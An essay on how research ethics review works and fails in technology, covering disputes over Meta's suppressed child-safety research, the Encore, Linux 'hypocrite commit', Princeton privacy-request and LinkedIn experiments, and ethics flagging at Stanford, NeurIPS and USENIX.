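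The FTC is one outside constraint on Meta. It reached an agreement with Facebook in 2012 over users' personal information, and current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that privacy reviews became compulsory because of it. A $5 billion settlement followed in 2020. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court in Washington, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over that settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

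### Disputes over suppressed research

Critics of internal review say that it protects the company from embarrassment and lawsuits, whether or not it protects users. Protecting the company often protects users too, since a study that injures people is bad for business. But the two aims conflict when research shows that the company's products do harm. The company may then protect itself best by stopping the study, even though finishing it and acting on the results would be safest for users.

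Google faced this accusation in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on the ethics of AI, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She objected and left the company within days. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and had reached internal review only a day before its deadline. A conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. Google investigated Gebru's departure but did not publish its findings.

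Any scientific reviewer might make Dean's complaints, so the episode does not prove that Google was protecting itself. The wider pattern is stronger evidence. Techzine, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. In one case that Reuters described, a senior manager reviewing a study of recommendation software told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they should not hide from the real challenges, but a reviewer who cared only about accuracy would not have needed to mention tone.

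The allegations against Meta are more serious. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* hearing that the company had suppressed their work on children's safety. Sattizahn had been at Meta for six years and Savage for about four, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025).

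Sattizahn's main example was an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother on Meta's virtual reality headsets. Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, according to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*. He also told senators that Meta's legal department had repeatedly blocked his efforts to reveal safety flaws, according to *Senate Hearing Reveals Meta Buried Research into Online Child Abuse*, an account by the campaign group Concerned Women for America.

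Meta rejected the accusation. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said it rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (quoted in Savage, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*). She also said Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had produced research on youth safety. Savage called this untruthful, and Sattizahn called Meta's replies "dishonest, at best" (Sattizahn, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*).

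Both sides could be right about the facts they chose to mention, because a company with no blanket ban can still block particular studies. A company can also have a proper reason to delete a recording, since privacy laws limit what it may keep about a young child without a parent's consent. But those laws would not stop it from keeping an anonymous note that a child had reported abuse.

The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025) reports that senators from both parties wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a week after the hearing. Eleven years after Schroepfer's announcement, they demanded the underlying research and the company's procedures for reviewing research proposals.

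### What the courts made of Meta's lawyers

Stronger evidence came from the District of Columbia's 2023 consumer protection lawsuit against Meta. Meta handed over four internal documents, then tried to take them back, claiming they contained confidential legal advice. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes their contents, and Meta did not dispute that the documents were genuine.

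The four documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two, researchers pass on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of their research showing that the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third concerns the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounts legal advice about a presentation researchers planned to give executives on the harmful content teenagers were seeing.

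Conversations between lawyers and clients are normally confidential, but not if the client uses the advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that this exception applied because she found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

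Two California courts disagreed with Williams about the same documents. Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, according to Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*. About a week later, Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported that a federal judge in California had found that the exception did not apply. A state court in Los Angeles agreed three days after the federal judge's order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), written in support of Meta, sets out both courts' reasoning. The federal judge had sworn statements from employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found no sign that Meta had destroyed the research, since the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed.

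Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to intervene, and the court refused in July 2026. According to a summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the court held that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error". Meta had to meet a demanding test, so the refusal does not mean that the appeal judges would have ruled as she did.

The court dispute was about whether Meta could keep the lawyers' advice secret. According to the Chamber, neither California court denied that the lawyers had influenced the research, and the surviving "before" and "after" versions suggest that researchers made changes. The Chamber argues that this is ordinary legal work. Lawyers often correct a draft in which one employee's guess reads like the company's conclusion, which can make the document more accurate. But the D.C. documents also describe lawyers trying to block research, which goes well beyond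 correcting a draft.

Under the Los Angeles ruling, a company can keep legal advice confidential when the advice concerns the direction of future research, how to describe it or whether to publish it, provided that the company does not destroy or conceal evidence. This should worry anyone who hopes that internal research will expose harm, because lawyers could persuade researchers not to run a study without destroying any evidence.

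The court's order doesn't mention Facebook's five experts, who may have protected participants well while lawyers elsewhere in the company protected Meta. The emotion study may have harmed its participants, but an interview about what a teenager has seen online is not harmful in that way. Blocking such an interview spares participants very little and may leave other teenagers exposed to whatever harm it would have found. A company that counted every blocked study as a success for its review process would wrongly include interviews like these.

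Companies can also cite privacy as a reason to stop research by outsiders. When Facebook shut down a New York University project that studied advertising on its platform, it pointed to its agreement with the FTC. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the agency then told Zuckerberg in a public letter that the agreement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

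In August 2026 Meta settled with the attorneys general of 48 states over alleged harms to minors. The deal involved payments and design changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms* (2026). Law360 reports in *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* that nearly every state attorney general has since asked Congress for stronger protections.

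### What the staff say

Interviews with people who do this work suggest that the pressure on them is usually more mundane than an order to delete a recording. In a study published in 2021, Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Interviewees often complained that nobody was accountable for the work, that incentives worked against it, and that managers acted only in response to outside pressure. This fits Krieger's description of Meta, where product teams had to launch quickly and reviewers slowed them down. People who choose to talk to researchers may be unusually frustrated, and 26 interviews cannot show how common these problems are across the industry or how many harmful projects the staff stopped.

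Observation avoids part of this problem because the researcher does not have to rely on what people remember or choose to say. Meta gave one outsider unusual access when it worked with academics to study its effect on the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched 350 online meetings and carried out 41 interviews with Meta researchers and members of the academic team, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner thought the studies were rigorous and ethical, but he did not recommend the partnership as a model. He called the academics' position "independence by permission" because Meta controlled the data and had chosen to let them in. Everyday research at Meta may get less careful treatment than this high-profile project, which had an outside observer.

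## Which harmful experiments never reach a reviewer?

Even the most careful reviewer cannot stop an experiment that nobody submits. Researchers seldom need to hide anything to avoid review, because there are four ordinary reasons for deciding that an experiment does not need it:

- The work is product improvement, not research.
- It studies a machine, a procedure or an organisation, not people.
- The researchers only analyse data that already exist.
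- A partner institution runs the experiment, so review is its job.

Cornell relied on the last two reasons when it decided it had nothing to review in Facebook's emotion study. All four can be true, but none depends on how much harm the experiment might do.

### Encore

Researchers who want to know which websites a government blocks usually have to try the sites from inside the country. Earlier projects relied on volunteers who installed special software. Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, computer scientists who began the work at Georgia Tech, used the browsers of people who had not volunteered. Burnett and Feamster (2015), in *Encore*, describe how it worked:

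1. The owner of a website adds one line of code to a page.
2. When someone opens the page, the code makes the visitor's browser request something, such as a small image, from a second website. The visitor sees nothing.
3. The browser sends the result to the researchers' server.
4. If requests from one country keep failing while requests from elsewhere succeed, that country is probably blocking the second site.

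At least 17 website owners installed the code. Between May 2014 and January 2015, the researchers collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries. They confirmed known blocks, such as Pakistan's block on YouTube.

Encore put website visitors at risk by making their browsers try to open a forbidden site without their knowledge. *Bit by Bit* gives the example of a banned political group's website. A government that logs internet traffic would see the visitors trying to open it.

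Burnett and Feamster talked informally to Georgia Tech's IRB before they started, and concluded from those talks that the project was not human-subjects research. In March 2014 they began collecting data with a list of more than 300 web addresses. Within about a week they were discussing the ethics with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and in May they cut the list to a few sites "out of ethical concern". The published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers routinely contact anyway because so many pages contain their buttons and videos. The shorter list was a real safeguard, but the researchers adopted it themselves, about two months after strangers' browsers began running tests.

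The Georgia Tech board formally declined to review Encore in September 2014, after reviewers at one conference had reacted sceptically. Princeton's board, which Feamster consulted after moving there, took the same view in February 2015. The project did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information, so neither board assessed the danger to users.

SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, published the paper with a statement that it did not endorse the technique or the experiments. The organisers would have rejected the paper without reading it if the authors had not consulted their boards. They accepted it partly because the boards "did not flag the research as unethical". But the boards had only decided that the work was outside their remit, as Cornell's board had in the Facebook case.

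Burnett and Feamster argue that consent was impractical, because they would have had to explain how browsers work to people in dozens of languages. They add that consent would not have made anyone safer, and might have left users unable to deny knowing about the request. They also point out that the alternative is for activists to run the tests at great personal risk, which is a serious concern, though activists at least choose the risk. *No Encore for Encore*, by Narayanan and Zevenbergen, reports that the conference's reviewers believed most users in censored countries would have refused. If the reviewers were right, asking for consent would have shown that most of the people at risk did not want to take part.

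Burnett and Feamster do not report that anyone got into trouble, but they had little chance of finding out because they did not know who the users were. That is also why the review boards concluded that they had nothing to review.

### Flawed patches for Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on servers and phones. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could hide a security flaw in a small patch that looked like a helpful repair. In August 2020, they emailed three flawed patches to the maintainers from anonymous accounts.

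*Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) describes the researchers' precautions. Each patch fixed a real but minor bug in fewer than five lines, while introducing the missing condition for a more serious one. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to use the patch and offer a correct version. None of the three flawed patches entered the kernel.

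The researchers did not consult their IRB beforehand, because they thought they were studying a procedure, not people. A leading security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, accepted their paper and ranked it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed it up.

In November 2020 Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter, and other researchers objected. The conference's chairs asked the authors to consult their IRB. The board, ruling months too late, decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The organisers later read the documents the board had received and concluded that the researchers had given it too little detail about the experiment (IEEE S&P, 2021).

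A fuller description might not have changed the ruling. Lehigh University's *irb frequently asked questions* classifies gathering data through interaction with an individual as human-subjects research, even when the data are not private. Sending someone a patch and waiting for a reply would seem to meet that standard. But the federal definition also requires the information to be *about* the person, and Wu and Lu could argue that theirs was about how Linux handles patches. The conference's organisers debated the question at length and did not agree.

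They did agree that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected and broken the principles of the Menlo Report. They thought researchers could have learned at least as much, with far less potential for harm, from a controlled experiment on a simulated software project. They also found the paper's account of the patches misleading in places. Maintainers had rejected the flawed patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the bugs, so the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

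The experiment had consequences well beyond the three emails. In April 2021 the same group sent the maintainers more patches from a different project. University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes these patches as well-intentioned but poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable version, no longer trusted the university and barred it from contributing. The department suspended the research on the day it learned of the ban, according to University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021).

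Five days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper and apologised for making the community a subject of research without its permission. Developers had to recheck the university's earlier contributions. The official report on the affair thanks 85 of those developers, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The conference created an ethics committee for 2022 that can reject a paper whatever an IRB has decided, but it too would see most experiments only after they had run.

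### Privacy requests from invented customers

European and Californian privacy laws let people ask many organisations what personal data they hold. In 2021 Ross Teixeira and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton and Gunes Acar of Radboud University tested how websites handle such requests. According to the project's website, their software searched popular sites for a suitable email address and estimated how likely it was to be the right one. The software sent nothing if the likelihood was low, an email describing the study if it was fairly high, and one or several emails that seemed to come from members of the public if it was higher still.

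One of these emails reached the owner of a hobby website that ranked about 350,000th on the researchers' list of popular sites. It asked about the site's compliance with California's privacy law and cited a section that supposedly required a reply within 45 days. In *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*, the owner describes fearing a lawsuit over a personal project. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that bloggers and nonprofit organisations received the emails too.

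The method resembles "secret shopper" research, in which investigators pose as customers to see how a business treats them. A false legal request can burden a business much more than a false customer in a shop, who may waste a few minutes of an assistant's time. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes a lawyer with more than a decade of experience in privacy law who would have needed to do research before answering. The lawyer warned that many small businesses would have to pay outside counsel.

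The team had sent Princeton's IRB an application detailing its methods, and the board decided that the study was not human-subjects research. The study was about websites' policies and practices, and the emails did not ask for personal information. If the application was as detailed as the team says, a better one would not have changed the decision, which followed from the definition of human-subjects research. The title of a blog post about the affair, *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too*, sums up the objection, since on a small website a person has to open the email and worry about it.

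After review failed to stop the study, complaints from recipients led the team to stop sending the emails on 15 December 2021. Mayer apologised, and the team told recipients to disregard the messages. By the end of the month it had deleted every response, so the study burdened website owners and produced no data.

### LinkedIn's experiments on 20 million people

LinkedIn, a professional networking site, suggests new contacts to its members through a feature called People You May Know. In 2015 and 2019, it randomly assigned some members to see more people with whom they shared many contacts (strong ties) and others to see more people with whom they shared few (weak ties). The first wave covered more than 4 million people and the second more than 16 million.

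Sociologists have long suspected that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because they hear about different jobs. According to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*, Sinan Aral of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues found that LinkedIn's adjustments had already created the experiment they needed to test this idea. Their results, published in *Science* in 2022, showed that moderately weak ties worked best. Contacts who shared about 10 connections with a member were much more useful than those who shared more than 20, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. Members who had received more suggestions of moderately weak ties were twice as likely to get a job where those contacts worked.

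MIT's IRB approved the study, according to the published paper, which mentions no review at LinkedIn. The board cannot have approved the 2015 wave in advance, because the researchers thought of using it only after it had finished. It is less clear whether the board approved the 2019 wave before it began. LinkedIn did not directly answer when the New York Times asked how the company had considered the long-term effects on members' employment. *Science* said it had understood that the experiments complied with LinkedIn's user agreement, but that does not show that anyone weighed the risks.

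LinkedIn defends the tests as ordinary product work. It designed them to improve its suggestions, and said it had followed its own policies and answered important questions "without any experimentation on members". That last claim contradicts a paper that reports millions of "experimental subjects". *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent*, an essay on the Hastings Center's bioethics forum, objects that none of these people knew they were in an experiment.

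Aral argued more convincingly, much as Meyer did in defending Facebook, that a company treats its members more fairly by testing two versions and then giving everyone the better one than by guessing. LinkedIn had to suggest *someone*, and before the tests nobody knew which suggestions would help most. But the New York Times reported that LinkedIn had not changed People You May Know because of the study, although it had used the findings in other features, such as one that tells members when a contact is hiring. So members who got less useful suggestions had not yet received the improvement that was supposed to justify the test.

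Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist and co-author, said that "no one was put at a disadvantage to find a job". He may have meant that no version was worse than LinkedIn's usual one. But the groups did differ from one another, which is how the researchers got their result. Members found about 600,000 jobs during the second wave, so a change affecting 1% of them would affect 6,000 jobs. Some people who lost out may not have been on LinkedIn, since a job that goes to one applicant is no longer open to the others.

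A reviewer might reasonably have let the tests run anyway. At Facebook, where a research lead can quickly approve routine product work, a small change to suggested contacts could easily have passed as routine. Still, somebody should have asked beforehand how large a difference in job prospects LinkedIn would tolerate and when it would stop a version that was doing badly, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

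### The bystander gap

Human-subjects rules grew out of medicine, where the person being studied is usually also the person who might be injured. A patient in a drug trial supplies the data and suffers any side effects, so a board that protects research subjects protects most of the people in danger. In experiments on computers, the risk often falls on people who aren't being studied. Encore gathered data about governments' filters, possibly harming people browsing the web, and the Princeton team gathered data about privacy policies, harming the people who ran the websites.

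Broadening the definition of a human subject would bring only some of these harms under review. If Minnesota's board had counted the maintainers as subjects, it would have had to consider the deception and their wasted time. But the worst possible outcome was a security flaw reaching the people who run Linux, and nobody could call all of them subjects of the study. Nobody could call the others at the university subjects either, though they lost the right to contribute to Linux because of a study they had nothing to do with.

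Organisations are not human subjects either, so a small charity's legal bill would not count as harm to one, although the loss is real. Damage to the trust that shared systems depend on is even harder to assign to a particular victim. After the Minnesota study, maintainers had reason to suspect honest newcomers, and no one could have consented to that on everyone's behalf.

Automation makes bystanders easy to overlook. Narayanan and Zevenbergen observe that computer scientists value methods that reach more people without extra effort, whereas researchers who experiment on people try to use as few subjects as they can. The Menlo Report recommends systematically analyzing everyone with a stake in a study. Researchers can do this for a hospital ward, but not for everyone in 170 countries who might open a web page.

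### The case for narrow rules

A rule covering every experiment that could affect someone would also cover a great deal of harmless activity. One reader on LWN argued that it would apply to shops that vary their prices to see what sells, to people who post a provocative comment to see the reaction, and even to someone who submits an honest patch and later describes it in a paper. The reader also thought that comparing the Linux study to medical experiments trivialised the abuses that led to research ethics.

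The volume of harmless work matters because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 tests a year and 10 of them are harmful. If reviewers see every test, catch 7 of the harmful ones and wrongly object to 2% of the harmless ones, they will raise about 207 objections, about 200 of them to harmless tests. Staff would soon learn that nearly all objections are false alarms, and might stop taking the seven valid ones seriously.

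Broad rules can also prevent valuable research. Narayanan and Zevenbergen judged that Encore had significant benefits and that researchers could reduce its potential harms. They worried that scientists may abandon whole areas of work if they cannot predict ethics decisions. Sending every study to an IRB would not guarantee a competent review either. IEEE S&P's organisers warned that many ethical problems in computer security, such as how to disclose a newly discovered flaw, may be completely unfamiliar to IRBs.

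These are good reasons not to send every price change to a committee, but they don't justify reviewing only research that has a human subject. Under that rule, a harmless interview about someone's working day goes to the IRB office, while an attempt to get a security flaw past the maintainers of Linux goes ahead without review.

Getting permission from the people responsible for a system is sometimes an easier alternative to a full review. The LWN reader mentioned employers who send their own staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. Another reader replied that somebody senior will have authorised such a test, and that staff have usually accepted terms that allow it. Similarly, when Wu and Lu withdrew their paper, they wrote that they should have asked the Linux community's leaders to approve the study first. A few leaders could have agreed without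 warning the maintainers who would receive the patches. This approach was not possible for Encore, because nobody could give permission on behalf of web users in 170 countries, and the governments that claim to speak for some of them were doing the censoring.

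## What do reviewers of computing research flag?

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, most academic and corporate ethics committees review only research on human subjects, which leaves out many AI projects. A few universities and conferences let reviewers consider harm to anyone the work might affect, and their records show which harms reviewers raise. Facebook and Microsoft have described their reviews but not what reviewers object to, so the best counts of objections come from Stanford University and academic conferences.

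### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 Stanford created a review for risks that its IRB does not cover. Its leverage is money. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) funds AI research, and it releases a grant only after the researchers have completed the review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe the process, which they designed:

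1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant application. It sets out the project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, and says what the researchers will do about them.
2. HAI chooses the proposals it would like to fund and sends them to a faculty panel, whose members have included philosophers, historians, doctors and computer scientists.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a different background. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see only the comments.
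4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must reply.
5. The two sides exchange messages or meet until the panel is satisfied, or until it gives up and recommends against funding.

HAI makes the final decision, so the panel can delay a grant but cannot refuse one. Researchers can also look for money elsewhere.

One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whose data would train the tutors, whether they would replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The panel accepted the researchers' promise to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it on diverse groups of students and consult experts on educational equity.

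In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It required a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and three of those ten went through more than one round. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects, but in the end the panel supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the risks in the 35 small proposals by theme. The right-hand column counts only risks that the proposing researchers had not already mentioned.

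| Risk | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where panellists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| IRB matters, such as consent and data security | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Other privacy risks | 4 | 1 |
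| Errors by the tool or its user | 2 | 4 |

Panellists added at least one new risk to 26 of the 35 proposals, which suggests that a second reader can catch risks researchers miss. But the panel let 18 of those 26 through without requiring a reply. In one, researchers wanted to analyse satellite-style images for environmental purposes. They admitted that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the data to build their own. The panellists objected that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, then let the project proceed without an answer.

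By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. In a submission to the National Science Foundation, a federal funder of research, Stanford HAI (2024) reported how often each of the main risks arose in the institute's projects:

- bias, 80%
- deliberate misuse, 61%
- worsening inequality, 60%
- loss of privacy, 45%
- errors by the AI tool, 34%
- excluding affected communities, 26%
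- user error, 23%

These percentages are not directly comparable with the first-year counts, because the categories changed. From the second year, the instructions also listed the issues that panellists had raised most often, so some researchers may now mention bias because it is on the list.

Prompting can also reveal dangers that researchers would otherwise overlook. One team proposed software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. An example in the instructions made the researchers realise that someone could use it to design poisons. They planned to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to go further. After consulting federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, they decided that existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel for help. Stanford then began developing a framework for addressing the misuse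 of AI in biomedicine.

### Satisfied researchers and safer research

After the first year, researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, although about a third would only if they had to. About 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and 73% thought it had made public criticism less likely.

Interviews with 16 researchers suggested that the review had a more modest effect. Four named a specific change they had made, and one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect, and the last said the panel's advice concerned data the team had already collected.

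These results are encouraging for a new process, since researchers who resent a review will look for ways around it, but they are weak evidence that anyone is safer. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure researchers' attitudes before the review, and some researchers had applied for the grant because it included one. The evaluation had no comparison group of unreviewed projects. A third of the small projects did not answer the survey, and their researchers may have been the ones who liked the process least. Making public criticism less likely also does not necessarily make harm less likely, since researchers can avoid criticism by describing their project more carefully.

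Even a real change to a project may not address the risk. One team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, and knew that oppressive employers might use them to monitor staff. The panel asked for specific design features to prevent this. The researchers explained how they would protect the data they collected, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. The panel settled for a promise to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. That might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer who had bought the sensors from using them to monitor staff.

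Someone would also have to check that researchers kept their promises. At the time of the evaluation, Stanford was still arranging to ask for a brief update in each project's annual report. Most of the harms the panel listed would come later, after other people had used the research, and by then it would be hard to tell whether a professor's comment in 2020 had made any difference.

### Flagged papers at NeurIPS

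NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that began requiring impact statements in 2020, reviews far more work than Stanford does. Its ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for specialist ethics reviewers to examine. They flagged 474 of 10,858 submissions (4.4%) in 2022 and 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) in 2023, according to NeurIPS.

The next table shows their reasons. The 2022 and 2023 figures cover only the main track, which excludes papers about new datasets and benchmarks. A paper can count in several rows. The 2021 figures are from NeurIPS's review of that year's process.

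| Reason for the flag | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias or unfairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Poor evaluation of data or algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Harmful applications or impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Research practice, such as missing IRB approval | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |

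In 2021 reviewers worried most about harmful applications and privacy. In 2023 bias was well ahead, appearing in 31% of flagged main-track papers. NeurIPS had changed its review form in the meantime, so the shift doesn't by itself show that AI research had become more biased or reviewers more alert to bias. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without giving a reason, and they did so for 80 papers. They chose "I don't know" for 38. From 2023 they had to choose at least one specific area. Flagged main-track papers rose by only 9%, from 362 to 395, while the number of areas marked on them nearly doubled, from 295 to 588. Part of that increase came from a new category for breaches of the conference's code of ethics. The new form probably explains much of the overall rise in marked areas, though not why bias rose so much faster than privacy.

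NeurIPS took the fall in the overall flag rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be right, but the rate would also fall if overloaded reviewers stopped noticing problems. The workload has grown since, with submissions reaching 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If reviewers had flagged these submissions at the main track's 2023 rate of 3.2%, about 690 papers would have gone to ethics review. NeurIPS does not seem to have published the actual number for any year after 2023.

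A flag is also only a request for a closer look. In its account of 2023, NeurIPS does not report how many of the 502 flagged papers it rejected on ethical grounds or accepted on condition that the authors made changes. Outsiders cannot work this out from the reviews either. Under its current rules, NeurIPS (2026) does not publicly label flagged papers, and only authors whose papers are accepted may choose to publish their ethics reviews.

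### Ethics committees at security conferences

Security researchers are more likely than most computer scientists to experiment on systems that other people depend on. USENIX Security, one of the field's four leading conferences, has had an ethics committee since 2022. In 2024 the conference received 2,176 valid submissions and had accepted 382 by the time it published its proceedings. USENIX (2024) reports that at least two committee members looked at every paper that raised a possible ethical concern, but does not give the number of such papers.

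For 2025, the organisers required every author to discuss ethics and asked reviewers to evaluate the ethics of every submission. In the first round, the conference rejected more than 20% of papers, mainly because they lacked an ethics section (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, 2026). For 2025 as a whole, the conference received 2,385 submissions and rejected 350 for breaking the submission policies, according to the chairs' figures quoted in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025).

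Those numbers mostly measure paperwork rather than strict ethical enforcement. A harmless cryptography paper would fail this check if it left out the section, while a paper on a reckless experiment would pass if the section was well written, and reviewers would then have to spot the problem themselves.

The rules have improved more than the figures indicate. In 2025, USENIX told authors to consider "the full spectrum of stakeholders" and to think about financial loss, psychological harm and human rights violations. For 2026, it required a separate page analysing how the work affects each stakeholder group, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). An author who follows these instructions has to think about bystanders, as the Menlo Report recommended in 2012.

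Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers published at the four leading security conferences in 2024. When authors discussed ethics, they mostly wrote about ethics board approval, protecting human subjects and responsible disclosure, which means warning the maker of a flawed product before publishing the flaw. They seldom weighed the harms of the research against its benefits. The sample leaves out any papers that reviewers rejected on ethical grounds.

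An ethics committee normally sees only the papers that other reviewers flag, and those reviewers are mostly technical specialists. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior figures who had helped to run conferences. One interviewee said that the papers with the most ethical problems are "the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable". Compulsory ethics sections are meant to make such researchers consider ethics, but two junior researchers admitted to copying theirs from other papers or using a language model to write them.

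The committees can only make recommendations, which the conference's chairs may accept or reject, and by then the experiment is over. Some harms can still be avoided. If researchers have found a flaw in a product and not told its maker, the committee can insist that they do so before the paper appears. But it can't help participants whom the researchers have already mistreated. Several junior interviewees wanted to consult a committee before starting work. Two senior interviewees said that such a service once existed but closed because few people used it. One reason given was that the authors who most need advice may be the least likely to think of asking.

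### Would another reviewer flag the same problem?

If two panels would raise different objections to the same project, what gets flagged depends partly on luck. No one appears to have sent identical computing proposals to separate ethics panels to test whether their objections differ.

Bernstein and colleagues report very high agreement between two researchers who sorted written comments into themes. Their average kappa was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This measures whether the researchers agreed that a comment was about, say, misuse, not whether two panellists would both have thought of misuse. The Stanford team expected panellists' overall levels of concern to be similar, and said that agreement on particular risks still needed study.

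On nine of the 35 small proposals in the Stanford data, one panellist had no comments while another did, which is a hint of how much readers differ. The difference is partly intended, because Stanford pairs people from different fields so that they will notice different things. But a project with only one reader could easily have received no comments.

Reviewers at security conferences also seem to judge ethics inconsistently, though the evidence is anecdotal. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers, including reviewers and ethics committee members, and found that they used different values to judge papers and reached inconsistent decisions. One of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept the same paper.

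### Which risks go unmentioned, and why

Reviewers of computing research clearly think about misuse. It came up in 61% of projects at Stanford, and harmful applications were the most common reason for a flag at NeurIPS in 2021. Accidents during the experiment are much harder to find in the records. None of Stanford's published categories specifically covers harm to outsiders while a study is running. Its "errors by the tool" category mostly covers mistakes after someone has started using the finished product, such as a doctor trusting a wrong diagnosis. The closest category at NeurIPS, research practice, also covers things like documentation.

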